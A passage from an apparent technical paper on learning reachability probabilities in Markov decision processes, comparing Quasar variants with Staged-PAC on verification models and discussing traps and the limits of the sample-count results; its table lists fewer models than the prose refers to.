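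However, a different SSP can express the first example. In it, both the goal and the dead end finish the run, every step has zero cost, and finishing in the dead end costs 1. The two actions then have expected costs of 1/2 and 1/4, so the planner picks the better one. Without traps, every policy in the new SSP is proper, and the classical contraction applies. The 3/4 probability of reaching the goal is unattainable only when the original goal is the only state that can end the run.

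The experiments compared Quasar with Staged-PAC, which estimates the transition probabilities, on nine standard verification models. Each trial was limited to 36 hours. The table gives the median number of samples, over five trials, needed before the error in P* at the start state stayed below 0.01. Quasar-BR updates its numbers after a run ends, from the last step back to the first, while Quasar-Naive updates them during the run.

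| Model | P* at the start | Quasar-BR | Quasar-Naive | Staged-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | not reached |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | not reached |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | not reached |

Quasar-BR reached the required accuracy on all nine models, and Staged-PAC on two. But the smallest sample counts are weak evidence of how well Quasar estimates probabilities. On six models P* is 1, and a single successful run lets Quasar-BR copy the goal's value of 1 back to the start. On zeroconf, Quasar's starting value of 0 is already within 0.01 of the answer. The results for pacman and csma are more informative. Staged-PAC provides lower and upper bounds on P*, whereas Quasar gives a single estimate with no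 indication of its error.

Three of the nine models, the last three in the table, contained traps, which the experimenters merged before Quasar started. Merging is easy when the possible transitions are known, but a learner starts without knowing them and so faces the original difficulty again. P* at the rock is 1 if a boat has any chance of calling there, and 0 otherwise. After any finite number of steps without a boat, the learner still cannot be sure whether the rock is a trap.
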